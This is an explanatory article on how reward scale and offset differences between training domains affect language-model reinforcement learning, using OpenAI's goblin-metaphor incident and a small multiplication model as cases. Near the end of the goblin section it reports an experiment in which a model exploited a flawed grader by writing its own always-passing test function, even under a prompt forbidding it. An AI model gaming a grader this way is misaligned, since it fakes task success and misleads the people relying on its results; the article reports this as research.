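# How reward scale mismatches between task domains spread behaviors across domains

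## How one task domain comes to pay more, and what could carry its style elsewhere

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use reinforcement learning after the model has learned to predict text. They often train one model on many categories of task, or domains, in the same run, such as code, casual chat, mathematics, and requests that touch on safety. The scoring differs between domains. The reward for a program might be the share of its tests that it passes, which lies between 0 and 1, while the reward for a chat reply might be a number such as 8 or −3 assigned by a second neural network.

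When rewards are larger or easier to earn in one domain, the style that earns them might spread to others. Habits have appeared where nobody rewarded them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how goblin metaphors became common across ChatGPT after a reward meant for one playful personality. It is harder to establish whether the size of the reward affects this spread, and the answer depends on the details of how a reward changes the model.

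### From a reward to a change in the model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and write π(y|x) for the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to the RLHF Book, an online textbook, engineers start with a model that can already follow instructions, collect human judgments about which of two responses is better, and fit a reward model to those judgments. This network reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model.

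The usual way of fitting a reward model allows reward scales to differ between domains. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions therefore fit the comparisons equally well if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. If people only ever compare chat replies with chat replies and programs with programs, their judgments don't prevent the network from scoring all chat between 6 and 8 and all code between 0 and 2. The comparisons do determine the gap between a better and a worse response to the same prompt. The best-fitting gap is about 2.9 if people pick the better response 95 percent of the time, and about 0.4 if they pick it 60 percent of the time. A domain where quality is obvious therefore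 tends to get wider gaps than one where quality is a matter of taste.

Once rewards exist, the algorithm samples responses from the policy and changes the model's parameters, θ. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of a course on the subject, gives the core of the policy-gradient update in one line:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(y|x)

The gradient term ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which to move the parameters so that response y becomes more likely. The number Ψ sets how far to move, and its sign sets which way: a positive Ψ makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The raw reward can serve as Ψ, but it makes for noisy training, because a mediocre answer to an easy prompt can outscore an excellent answer to a hard one. So engineers subtract a baseline, a reference value for what one would expect to earn. Reward minus baseline is the advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO),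 now a standard algorithm for reasoning models, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes the advantage of response i as

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The last ingredient is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Engineers subtract this penalty from the reward because reward models have errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit them. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref.

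### Offset and scale

One domain can have larger rewards than another because of an offset or a difference in scale, and the two behave very differently. An offset is a constant amount added to every reward in a domain, as when chat replies score 8 and 6 while programs score 2 and 0. Scale is the size of the gap between better and worse responses within a domain, so a domain that scores responses 10 and 0 has a larger scale than one that scores them 1 and 0.

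With the KL penalty in place, the best possible policy has a known formula, which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here r(x,y) is the reward, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Suppose someone adds an offset c to every chat reward. Each numerator for a chat prompt grows by the factor exp(c/β), Z(x) grows by the same factor, and the policy stays where it was. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the same optimum in a form that makes the cancellation plain:

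log-odds of y₁ over y₂ = log-odds under π_ref + (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β

Rewards affect the odds between two responses to the same prompt only through the difference between them. If β is 1 and the two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, rewards of 8 and 6 give the better response odds of about 7.4 to 1, and so do rewards of 2 and 0.

Reward scale does not cancel out, because multiplying a domain's rewards by k also multiplies the last term, the gap over β, by k. In the example above, a gap of 10 instead of 2 raises the odds from 7.4 to 1 to about 22,000 to 1. A domain with wide gaps therefore ends up further from the reference policy, with its winning style more firmly fixed. The optimum depends on the reward and β only through their ratio, so scaling up the reward on a prompt by k is equivalent to dividing β by k on that prompt. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*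 (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) uses this equivalence to put more training pressure on hard problems. Lambert notes that many pipelines with checkable answers drop the KL penalty. In that case, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring responses whatever k is, and scale affects only how training gets there.

Z(x) is computed separately for each prompt, so the optimum for a code prompt doesn't depend on chat rewards, whatever their offset or scale. If training reached this optimum, a habit rewarded in chat would stay in chat, however large the reward. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use the optimum as a null model against which to measure what real training does.

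A higher average reward in chat does not by itself give the policy an incentive to write code in the style of chat. A video game character can stay in a room where it earns more points, but a language model in training does not choose its prompts. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony in Diversity*, write the multi-domain objective as a sum of each domain's average reward, weighted by the rate at which engineers sample prompts from that domain. If chat earns 7 on average and code earns 1, the policy can gain on a code prompt only by giving a response that the scorer for code rates more highly.

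### What a baseline does to an offset

Ideal training would end at the optimum, but actual training takes noisy steps, where the choice of baseline matters. For example, a batch might contain one chat prompt and one code prompt, with two sampled responses to each.

| Response | Reward | Minus the batch mean (4) | Minus the prompt's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, better | 8 | +4 | +1 |
| Chat, worse | 6 | +2 | −1 |
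| Code, better | 2 | −2 | +1 |
| Code, worse | 0 | −4 | −1 |

In the batch-mean column, the update reinforces the worse chat reply and suppresses the better program. But probabilities have to add up to 1, so the pushes within a prompt partly undo each other. Suppose that each prompt has only these two possible responses, each with probability one half, so that a push up on one is an equal push down on the other. Then the net push towards the better response is 2 for both chat and code, whichever mean is used. For chat, it is 4 − 2 with the batch mean and 1 + 1 with the prompt's own mean. For code, it is −2 + 4 with the batch mean and 1 + 1 with the prompt's own mean.

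The difference appears when both samples are the same reply. With the chat baseline held at 4, the net push towards the better reply is 8 if both samples are the better reply, and −4 if both are the worse one, which means the update favors the worse reply. The push still averages 2 over the four equally likely draws. With the baseline at 7, the true mean for that prompt, every draw gives a push of exactly 2.

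Lambert proves the general result by showing that a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response adds, in expectation, the baseline times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1. (The batch mean does include the response's own reward, but with independent samples this only shrinks the expected step slightly.) A poor baseline does add noise, however. Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the variance depends on the square of the distance between the baseline and the prompt's mean reward, so doubling an already large offset roughly quadruples the noise it adds. This noise may not average out over a finite training run. A chat habit that happened to be common in a batch rewarded well above the baseline could therefore get an early lead, and so could the habit's absence, since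 the noise is not biased toward any particular style.

The cancellation holds for samples drawn from the current policy, but training pipelines often use older ones. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, typically takes two to four steps on each batch, so after the first step the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. Engineers correct for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and they clip or truncate the ratio to keep any one sample from dominating the update. Han and Hu show that once the ratios are clipped or truncated, the weighted gradient terms no longer average to zero. Adding a constant to every reward then biases the expected update.

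*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows, in a derivation for one algorithm that truncates large importance ratios, that a baseline set too high makes the policy more deterministic, while one set too low keeps it from raising a response's probability far above its old value. In the two-domain batch, the shared baseline of 4 is too high for code and too low for chat, so under that algorithm the policy would become more deterministic in code, the domain with the lower rewards. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, study training on another policy's data without such ratios. They also find that a constant shift in the baseline changes what the policy learns, in their case by making it more conservative about responses that the data cover poorly. Baselines affect only variance in the textbook setting, but these results show that this does not hold in general.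 They do not show chat style spreading into code.

Subtracting each prompt's own mean removes the problem. If every chat reward rises by 6, so does the chat mean, and the advantages stay the same, with or without clipping. GRPO subtracts this mean by design. PPO subtracts the output of a learned value function, a network that predicts the reward to expect from each prompt, so it removes the problem only to the extent that those predictions are accurate. By contrast, standard REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, takes its baseline across the whole batch, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*. *Part I* (2025), a study of training tricks for reasoning models, describes a variant called REINFORCE++ that deliberately normalizes over the batch, on the argument that too much competition within a single prompt encourages the model to exploit the reward.

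### What a baseline leaves alone

Now suppose responses in one domain score 10 or 0, and responses in the other score 1 or 0. If half the responses to each prompt get the higher score, subtracting the prompt's mean gives +5 and −5 in the first domain and +0.5 and −0.5 in the second. Responses in the first domain therefore get ten times the weight in the update. No choice of baseline removes this difference, because a baseline shifts rewards without shrinking the gap between them. More samples don't average it out either, because it is part of the expected update.

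Dividing each domain's advantages by that domain's own standard deviation removes the tenfold difference in scale. The standard deviations are 5 and 0.5, so after division both domains give +1 and −1. Dividing by a single standard deviation computed over the whole batch keeps the tenfold difference, because both domains are divided by the same number. Knowing that a pipeline "normalizes advantages" is therefore not enough to tell whether it equalizes domains.

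Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation can give small reward differences too much weight. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares two groups of responses, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the other with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The first group spans a real difference in quality and the second hardly any, yet after division they carry about equal weight in training. In a diagnostic run on a model with 7 billion parameters, training that only subtracted the mean improved faster and peaked higher than training that also divided by the standard deviation. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, describes a related problem. Rewards on very easy or very hard questions have small standard deviations, so division inflates the weight of those questions. If nine of ten responses pass a test, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the one failure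 gets an advantage of −3. *Magistral* also compared normalizing within the prompt, normalizing within a minibatch and not normalizing, and found no significant difference in evaluation scores or in the growth of response length. This is somewhat reassuring about capability, but the comparison did not measure whether habits cross from one domain to another.

Per-domain normalization uses one mean and one standard deviation for each domain. A domain with scores of 10 and 0 then no longer outweighs one with scores of 1 and 0, but within a domain, a prompt whose responses differ in quality still affects training more than one whose responses do not. Equal scales do not guarantee equal influence, however. When an algorithm subtracts each prompt's own mean, as GRPO does, a group of responses that all earn the same reward gets advantages of zero, so a domain with many such groups has less influence.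 The form of GRPO that Yu and colleagues describe averages over every token in the batch, so a domain with long responses has more influence than one with short responses.

### Four routes between domains

The ideal optimum keeps domains separate, so any spread of behavior between them must come from something the optimum leaves out. There are four possible causes, and each would leave different evidence.

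The simplest explanation is that the reward model scores the style higher in every domain. A single network scores both chat and code, so if it has learned from chat comparisons to reward enthusiasm, it may also add a point for enthusiasm in a code review. The policy then learns to be enthusiastic in code because that raises its reward there. Normalization would not help, since the enthusiastic review would still outscore the plain one for the same prompt. Researchers can test this explanation by adding the style to responses in the second domain, or removing it, and checking whether the score changes.

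A reward offset that the baseline fails to remove could also be the cause, through the noise and bias described above. This requires a baseline that doesn't track the domain, and the sign would be updates that make good and bad responses alike more likely in the domain with the high rewards. If engineers switch to per-prompt means and the behavior persists in a repeated run, the offset was not the cause. This looks like the weakest of the four explanations for one particular style appearing in one particular place, because an offset shifts the reward of every response in its domain equally.

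The same parameters produce chat and code, so a training step that makes a phrase more likely after a chat prompt can also change its probability after a code prompt. Yu and colleagues explain that, to a first approximation, training on one prompt helps another when their gradients point in similar directions and hurts it when they point in opposite ones. Li and colleagues show that the terms linking one prompt to another vanish if every prompt has its own parameters. Reward scale most clearly affects other domains through these shared parameters. When the algorithm subtracts the mean reward but doesn't rescale the result, a reward gap ten times as wide gives a gradient ten times as long, and in a simple gradient step its effect on other prompts is also ten times as large. That effect could make the style either more common or rarer in other domains.

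The last route is supervised fine-tuning, which happens outside reinforcement learning. Developers often use a model's outputs as training examples, and a model trained on them learns to reproduce the text word by word, including habits nobody chose. If developers keep only the highest-scoring responses from a pool that mixes domains, an offset can badly skew the selection. In the two-domain batch, both chat replies score higher than both programs, so keeping the top half would keep even the worse chat reply and discard both programs. Changing the advantages can't remove a habit learned this way, so developers have to inspect the data.

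### Dominance, spread and the scale link

Discussions of the subject often conflate three claims. The first, dominance, is that one domain supplies most of the parameter update. This follows almost automatically from the arithmetic above when reward gaps differ tenfold and nobody rescales them, and an engineer can check it by measuring the size of each domain's gradient. Dominance implies little about style, since its only effect on the other domains may be to leave them undertrained.

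A behavior spreads when it is rewarded in one domain and becomes more frequent in domains where it was not rewarded. Showing this requires counting the behavior in those other domains before and after training, and ruling out that the reward model rewarded it there all along. Spread does not require one domain to dominate. Shared weights could carry a behavior out of a domain whose rewards have the same scale as the other domains', and model outputs reused as training data could carry it even with no difference in reward.

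The scale link is the claim that a larger reward scale in one domain causes more of its habits to spread to the others. The advice to fix unwanted habits by normalizing rewards depends on this claim, which is the hardest of the three to establish. Finding dominance and spread in the same training run is not enough, since they could have unrelated causes. To test the link, researchers could train the same model several times on the same prompts, changing only the factor k that multiplies one domain's rewards, and count how often that domain's habits appear in the other domains.

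## OpenAI's goblin metaphors

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model had become oddly overfamiliar in conversation. Staff began looking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175 percent since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" 52 percent. The model used the words as metaphors for faults and nuisances, and nobody at the company found this especially alarming.

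The habit may be older than GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blog, traced goblins and gremlins in its author's chats back to GPT-4o. The author at first took them for a deliberate imitation of humor on Tumblr, where people call themselves things like "art goblin". OpenAI also allows that the habit may have started earlier. If it did, the training that OpenAI later blamed amplified an existing habit.

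A larger rise in goblin mentions came with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses using ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could pick a personality, which OpenAI set with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. The Nerdy prompt asked for a playful, wise mentor who would undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, which makes goblin mentions about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

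OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly than the goblin metaphors did. andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls this reasonable but not enough, because internet culture supplies the vocabulary. The objection is fair, since a prompt that asks for whimsy will draw more whimsical words out of almost any model. OpenAI had to look at the rewards to show that training was at fault, because the clustering alone can't show it.

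### What the reward audit measured

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to audit responses that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. Codex compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out at once, scoring the responses with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

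Comparing responses to the same task was the right design, because responses to some tasks score high whatever their wording. A comparison across tasks would have confused this difference between tasks with the effect of the word.

Still, the 76.2 percent figure measures only how often responses with creatures scored higher, not by how much. A dataset where goblins added a hundredth of a point counts as much as one where they added five points. The comparison also doesn't establish that the word itself raised the score. Responses with goblins in them were probably more playful throughout, and the reward may have favored the playfulness instead. That reading fits OpenAI's description, in which some of the rewarded playful examples happen to contain a tic. Replacing "goblin" with a duller noun in the same response and scoring it again would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI reports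 no such test.

### Growth with and without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the reward explained why the model mentioned goblins so often with that prompt, but not why it also mentioned them without it. OpenAI then tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates grew by nearly the same proportion, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

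A simple model shows why equal relative growth points to something shared. Suppose the log-odds of a goblin in a response are the sum of two terms:

log-odds of a goblin under prompt c = a_c + s

The term a_c depends on the prompt and is much higher for the Nerdy prompt. The term s is a general tendency to mention goblins that applies under every prompt. If training raises s by 0.69, the odds of a goblin mention double under every prompt. The rate per 10,000 responses rises from 78 to about 155 with the Nerdy prompt and from 1 to about 2 without it, so both rates grow by the same proportion even though the first gains about 77 mentions and the second gains 1. If training had raised only the Nerdy term, the rate without the prompt would have stayed at 1. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that something common to both conditions changed.

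OpenAI's results are weaker evidence about what raised s. Direct transfer through the model's shared weights would raise it, but so would goblins in reused training data, or a second reward that slightly favored creatures in every condition. If OpenAI's curves come from a single run of reinforcement learning, with no supervised fine-tuning in the middle, they rule out reuse during that run, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they do. It also reports no control run without the Nerdy reward, so we can't tell how much the rate outside the Nerdy prompt would have risen anyway.

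Figures for the released models look less even. *ChatGPT goblins*, from the newsletter Learn AI Repeat, lists figures for the change in goblin use from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, apparently taken from one of OpenAI's charts.

| Personality | Change in goblin use, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Decline |

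Goblins became about 40 times as common under Nerdy and only 1.6 times as common under the default. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's test, which followed a model through training, while the table compares two products that may have differed in many ways, including who used them. But if the figures are right, a single shift shared across personalities can't fully explain the increase. The increase was smaller for more sober personalities, as one would expect if the habit spread mainly to prompts that call for a similar voice.

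### How reused outputs could carry the habit

OpenAI describes a loop that begins when a reward favors a playful style and some of the high-scoring examples contain a distinctive tic. The tic then becomes more common in the model's rollouts, the responses it generates during training. Developers use some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, and the model trained on them produces the tic even more readily. OpenAI adds that the model's outputs can also end up in preference data, the comparisons used to train reward models.

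The loop makes goblin mentions more common when the selection of training data favors them. Copying alone is not enough. If 2 percent of a model's responses mention goblins, and developers fine-tune it on a random sample of all its responses, then at best it learns to mention goblins 2 percent of the time. If responses with goblins are twice as likely as other responses to pass the developers' filter, their share of the kept data is about 3.9 percent after one round and about 7.5 percent after a second.

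Reusing a model's answers as training data can also move a habit from one prompt to another without changing how often it occurs overall. A developer might collect answers that the model gave under the Nerdy prompt and train on them under a plainer one, which teaches the model to give nerdy answers to everyone. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. It did not publish what share of the data these examples made up or which prompts accompanied them.

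Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested a similar scenario on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave Qwen3-4B the opening line of the Nerdy prompt, told it always to include a goblin, and kept the answers that included one. Then they fine-tuned models on those answers under various system prompts and counted mentions of goblins under prompts not used in training.

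How far the goblin habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0 percent of answers under that prompt and in 39.4 percent under other prompts. For Llama, the figures were 60.1 and 50.5 percent. After training under the Nerdy opening line, the habit was mostly limited to that line, where the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under other prompts.

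Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays unless told otherwise. They think this persona influences the model's behavior under every prompt, so a habit spreads to all prompts if training changes the default persona, but not if the model learns it under a distant one. They compared the models' internal activations under different prompts and found that the further a training prompt was from the default, the more the habit was confined to that prompt. The correlation, averaged over four behaviors, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

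How far persona training spread goblins to other prompts also depended on the model's earlier training. When the researchers trained a model to mention goblins only under one of three persona prompts, the goblin rate under other prompts averaged 0.4 percent. When they first trained it to mention goblins with no system prompt, the rate under those other prompts was already 46.4 percent, and further training under a persona prompt raised it to 68.0 percent. If large models behave similarly, goblins in ordinary fine-tuning data would both teach the habit directly and make later Nerdy training more likely to spread it.

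This makes reuse look important in OpenAI's case, but it doesn't rule out direct transfer. Every training answer in the goblin experiments contained a goblin, and the models learned by imitation, without a reward. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen on programming problems, under a prompt that told it to act as an expert programmer. The grader was flawed, and Qwen could earn full marks by writing its own test function that always passed. After training, Qwen exploited the flaw in 49.8 percent of its answers under the programmer prompt, 41.8 percent with no system prompt, and 53.6 percent under a prompt that forbade it. No outputs went back into fine-tuning data, so the behavior must have spread through the weights, which all the prompts share. However, exploiting a grader is very different from using a figure of speech, and neither experiment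 shows how much reuse and direct transfer each contributed at OpenAI.

### Why GPT-5.5 kept the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. Most of that drop could have happened without any change in the model. If Nerdy accounted for 66.7 percent of the mentions and its users moved to other personalities, the total would fall by about two thirds.

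OpenAI also removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. These measures address both routes it suspected, but only for models trained afterwards. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It launched without a Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison. This shows that the habit could persist without the prompt that had encouraged it. The contaminated fine-tuning data are an obvious explanation, but OpenAI does not say whether it also used the Nerdy reward to train GPT-5.5. It could have done so even though the released model had no Nerdy personality.

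Employees noticed the goblin metaphors when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to limit them. It banned mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it. The ban appeared twice in the same set of instructions. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reported that the instruction came to light in a file that OpenAI posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI later published a command that lets users remove it.

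An instruction like this suppresses a habit without removing it from the model, and it works only where the developer includes it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post written before OpenAI explained the cause, reports that LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, used no such instruction and confirmed the rise of creature words from its own traffic. In early May, after the fixes, TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) listed phrases from a long ChatGPT conversation about a presentation, including "the spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin". One conversation can't show how common the habit was, but it does show that it persisted.

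Tests by outsiders did not always detect the goblin habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes asking five GPT models short questions, ten times each. GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin when asked to discuss fantasy and adventure. When asked for a favorite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", it answered "garden" nine times, while the older GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times. The post took these results as evidence against a side effect of training on human feedback, but conceded the point after OpenAI published its explanation. A habit of using certain metaphors may not appear in one-word answers, so a test for whether it has spread has to sample the kind of writing in which it occurs.

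Zhao and colleagues offer a remedy that OpenAI does not mention. While training a habit under one prompt, they penalized the model for drifting from its original behavior under the default prompt. When they trained the goblin habit under "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut Qwen's goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 percent and slightly raised it under the training prompt. Adding the original model's default answers to the training data worked about as well. A developer could use either method without knowing which habit will spread, whereas OpenAI's filter needed a list of creatures.

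### How critics read the incident

In Northeastern University's *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026), Christoph Riedl, also of Northeastern, blames the way developers reward models and sees a systemic issue behind the quirk. *The goblins are the paperclips* makes a longer argument along these lines. The essay's title refers to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can into paperclips. It presents the goblins as evidence for one modest part of that story: a narrow reward produces a shortcut, which then appears where nobody rewarded it. This requires only a reward and shared parameters, not intelligent scheming. The essay also mocks the remedy as asking the model nicely to stop.

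The jibe is a fair criticism of the Codex instruction but not of the rest of OpenAI's response, which included removing the reward and filtering the data. The essay also overstates the evidence for the mechanism. It presents shared parameters and reused outputs as established causes, but OpenAI's results can't separate their effects.

Its best point is that a search can find the word "goblin" but not a slight change in how a model frames an ambiguous question. OpenAI's timeline supports this. The November check included the word because one researcher happened to have noticed it, and months passed before anyone traced the cause. Since OpenAI counted particular words, its test doesn't show whether the rest of the Nerdy manner spread with them.

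### "Particularly high rewards"

OpenAI writes that it unknowingly gave "particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors. Its audit compared responses with and without creatures under the same reward, the one for the Nerdy personality. The audit did not compare that reward with the rewards for code, mathematics or ordinary chat, so it does not show that the goblins spread because the Nerdy reward was larger than the others. A Nerdy reward that gave 0.9 to a response with a goblin and 0.7 to one without would fit OpenAI's findings, even if the reward for code ranged from 0 to 10.

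Knowing the reward values would not settle the question either, because OpenAI does not describe how it turned rewards into updates. Under GRPO's normalization, a reward gap of 0.2 would change the model as much as a gap of 20, and both would still favor the response with the goblin.

The case is strong evidence that the behavior spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, but it only suggests that the scale of the reward affected how far it spread. If the reward had favored creatures less strongly, the model would plausibly have produced fewer goblins under the Nerdy prompt and so fewer elsewhere, but OpenAI reports no run that varied the size of the reward. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the data together, so even a later model free of goblins would not show which measure had worked or what a smaller reward would have done.

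The incident is also an imperfect example of behavior spreading between task domains. The Nerdy condition was a system prompt, and a user could ask the same question with or without it, so the two conditions were far more alike than chat and code are. The goblins in Codex are a closer example because they appeared in programming work, but OpenAI does not report how often they appeared and says only that Codex is "quite nerdy".

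## A small multiplication model that shows how shared weights carry answers between prompts

OpenAI's goblin metaphors could have spread through shared weights, reused outputs or both. One way to isolate the effect of shared weights is to train again with a separate copy of the model for every prompt. Nobody could do that with ChatGPT, but Li and colleagues did it with a model that only answers single-digit multiplication problems.

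### A checker that accepts one wrong answer

The 64 prompts run from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and the 100 possible answers run from 00 to 99. The model is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with two layers and 101,706 parameters. It is small enough that the researchers could compute the exact probability of every answer to every prompt throughout training.

For each prompt, a checker gives a reward of 1 to the correct answer and to one particular wrong answer, and 0 to everything else. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. At one extreme, each prompt had its own, so the checker might accept 13 for 2 × 3 and 97 for 2 × 4. At the other, it accepted 13 for all 64 prompts. The checker always accepts one wrong answer per prompt, so the number of errors can't explain any difference in the results.

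Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the correct answer 44.1 percent of the time. Averaged over prompts, 12.8 percent of its rewarded answers were wrong. If training reached the ideal optimum, this share would not change, because the optimum preserves the odds between two answers that earn the same reward.

When each prompt had its own wrong answer, the wrong share fell to 0.025 and accuracy was 97.4 percent. When all prompts had the same wrong answer, the wrong share ended at 0.160 and accuracy was 84.0 percent. The number of prompts sharing a wrong answer no longer made a detectable difference once each prompt had its own copy of the transformer, with every copy starting from the same weights. With one wrong answer for all 64 prompts, the copies reached 95.9 percent accuracy, and the wrong share fell by 0.090.

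This is strong evidence that shared weights can carry behavior between prompts. The researchers showed that what a model learns on one prompt depends on the rewards for other prompts. But this does not quite demonstrate spread, because they measured the wrong answers on prompts where the checker rewarded those answers.

### The drift formula

The total effect of all prompts on one answer has an exact formula, which Li and colleagues take from earlier work:

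d/dt log π(y|x) = (1/N) · Σ_x′ Cov[ r(x′,y′), K((x,y),(x′,y′)) ]

K((x,y),(x′,y′)) = ∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y′|x′)

The left side of the first line is the drift, the rate at which the log-probability of answer y to prompt x changes during training. The right side averages the contributions from all N prompts, including x itself.

K measures the similarity of two gradients by taking their dot product. The first gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely after x, and the second does the same for y′ after x′. If K is positive, a small step along one gradient makes both answers more likely. If K is zero, the step has no effect on the other answer.

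The covariance is over the answers y′ that the model currently gives to x′. If answers with higher rewards also tend to have higher gradient similarity to answer y on prompt x, the covariance is positive and training on x′ makes y more likely on x. If reward and similarity are uncorrelated, training on x′ has no effect on y, however large the rewards on x′ are. With separate copies, K is zero between different prompts, so only a prompt's own term remains.

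*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives a version of the formula for language models and splits K into two parts. The first part depends on how similar the model's internal features are in two contexts. The average cosine similarity between different samples was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means identical directions. Tomihari proves that if the inner products of these features are never negative, then under this part of K alone, rewarding a word in one context gives that word the largest boost in every other context. The second part can distinguish better between contexts, so the proof does not mean that every rewarded word spreads everywhere.

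Forecasting tools are also starting to include influence between prompts. In *SimHack* (2026), a simulator for predicting when models will start to exploit errors in their rewards, outcomes on the prompts in one batch change the simulated behavior on all prompts.

### Why sharing can suppress an answer or amplify it

Suppose the model gives the answer 13 with the same probability p on every prompt, and the similarity between 13 on any two prompts is the same positive number κ. Considering only this link between identical answers, each prompt contributes

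κ · p · (r − V) / N

to the drift of 13. Here r is the reward for 13 on that prompt, and V is the prompt's average reward. If V is 0.5, each prompt that rewards 13 contributes +0.5 and each prompt that doesn't contributes −0.5, in units of κp/N. When only one prompt out of 64 rewards 13, the downward pushes outnumber the upward ones 63 to 1. When all 64 reward it, every push is upward.

As the model improves, the average reward rises. Once it reaches 0.9, a prompt that rewards 13 contributes +0.1 and one that doesn't contributes −0.9, so one prompt that doesn't reward 13 offsets nine that do. Under these assumptions, 13 becomes more likely only if the fraction of prompts that reward it exceeds the average reward.

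In a real model, prompts where the answer is more likely, or where its gradient is more similar, have more influence. Li and colleagues tested the role of probability with a starting model that gave one wrong answer about equally often on every prompt. They varied only which prompts the checker accepted that answer on. Whenever the checker rejected the answer on some prompts, shared weights suppressed it more than separate parameters did, even if the checker accepted it on half the prompts.

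The link between identical answers only partly explains the influence between prompts. It predicted the direction of the exact influence 93 percent of the time for the averages for each condition and training step, but only 70 percent of the time for individual prompts. The part it left unexplained was typically about as large as the influence itself.

### Learning rates and seeds

More sharing of the wrong answer led to more wrong answers at every learning rate where training did not diverge. Whether the proportion of wrong answers rose or fell overall depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The table gives the change in this proportion, averaged over ten runs with different random seeds. Adam is a common optimizer that adapts its step size for each parameter.

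| Training method and learning rate | Each prompt has its own wrong answer | All 64 prompts share one |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam, 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam, 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam, 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO, 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| Plain gradient descent, 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |
| Plain gradient descent, 1 | +0.153 | +0.771 |

The main figures, 0.025 and 0.160, come from the smallest learning rate that brought the checker's reward close to its maximum. At that setting, the ten runs with a single wrong answer for all prompts ended between 0.02 and 0.56. Their median was 0.11, slightly below the starting value, and the highest run pulled up the mean. So 0.160 is weak evidence that training amplifies a widely shared error. The runs with GRPO and with larger Adam steps are much stronger evidence.

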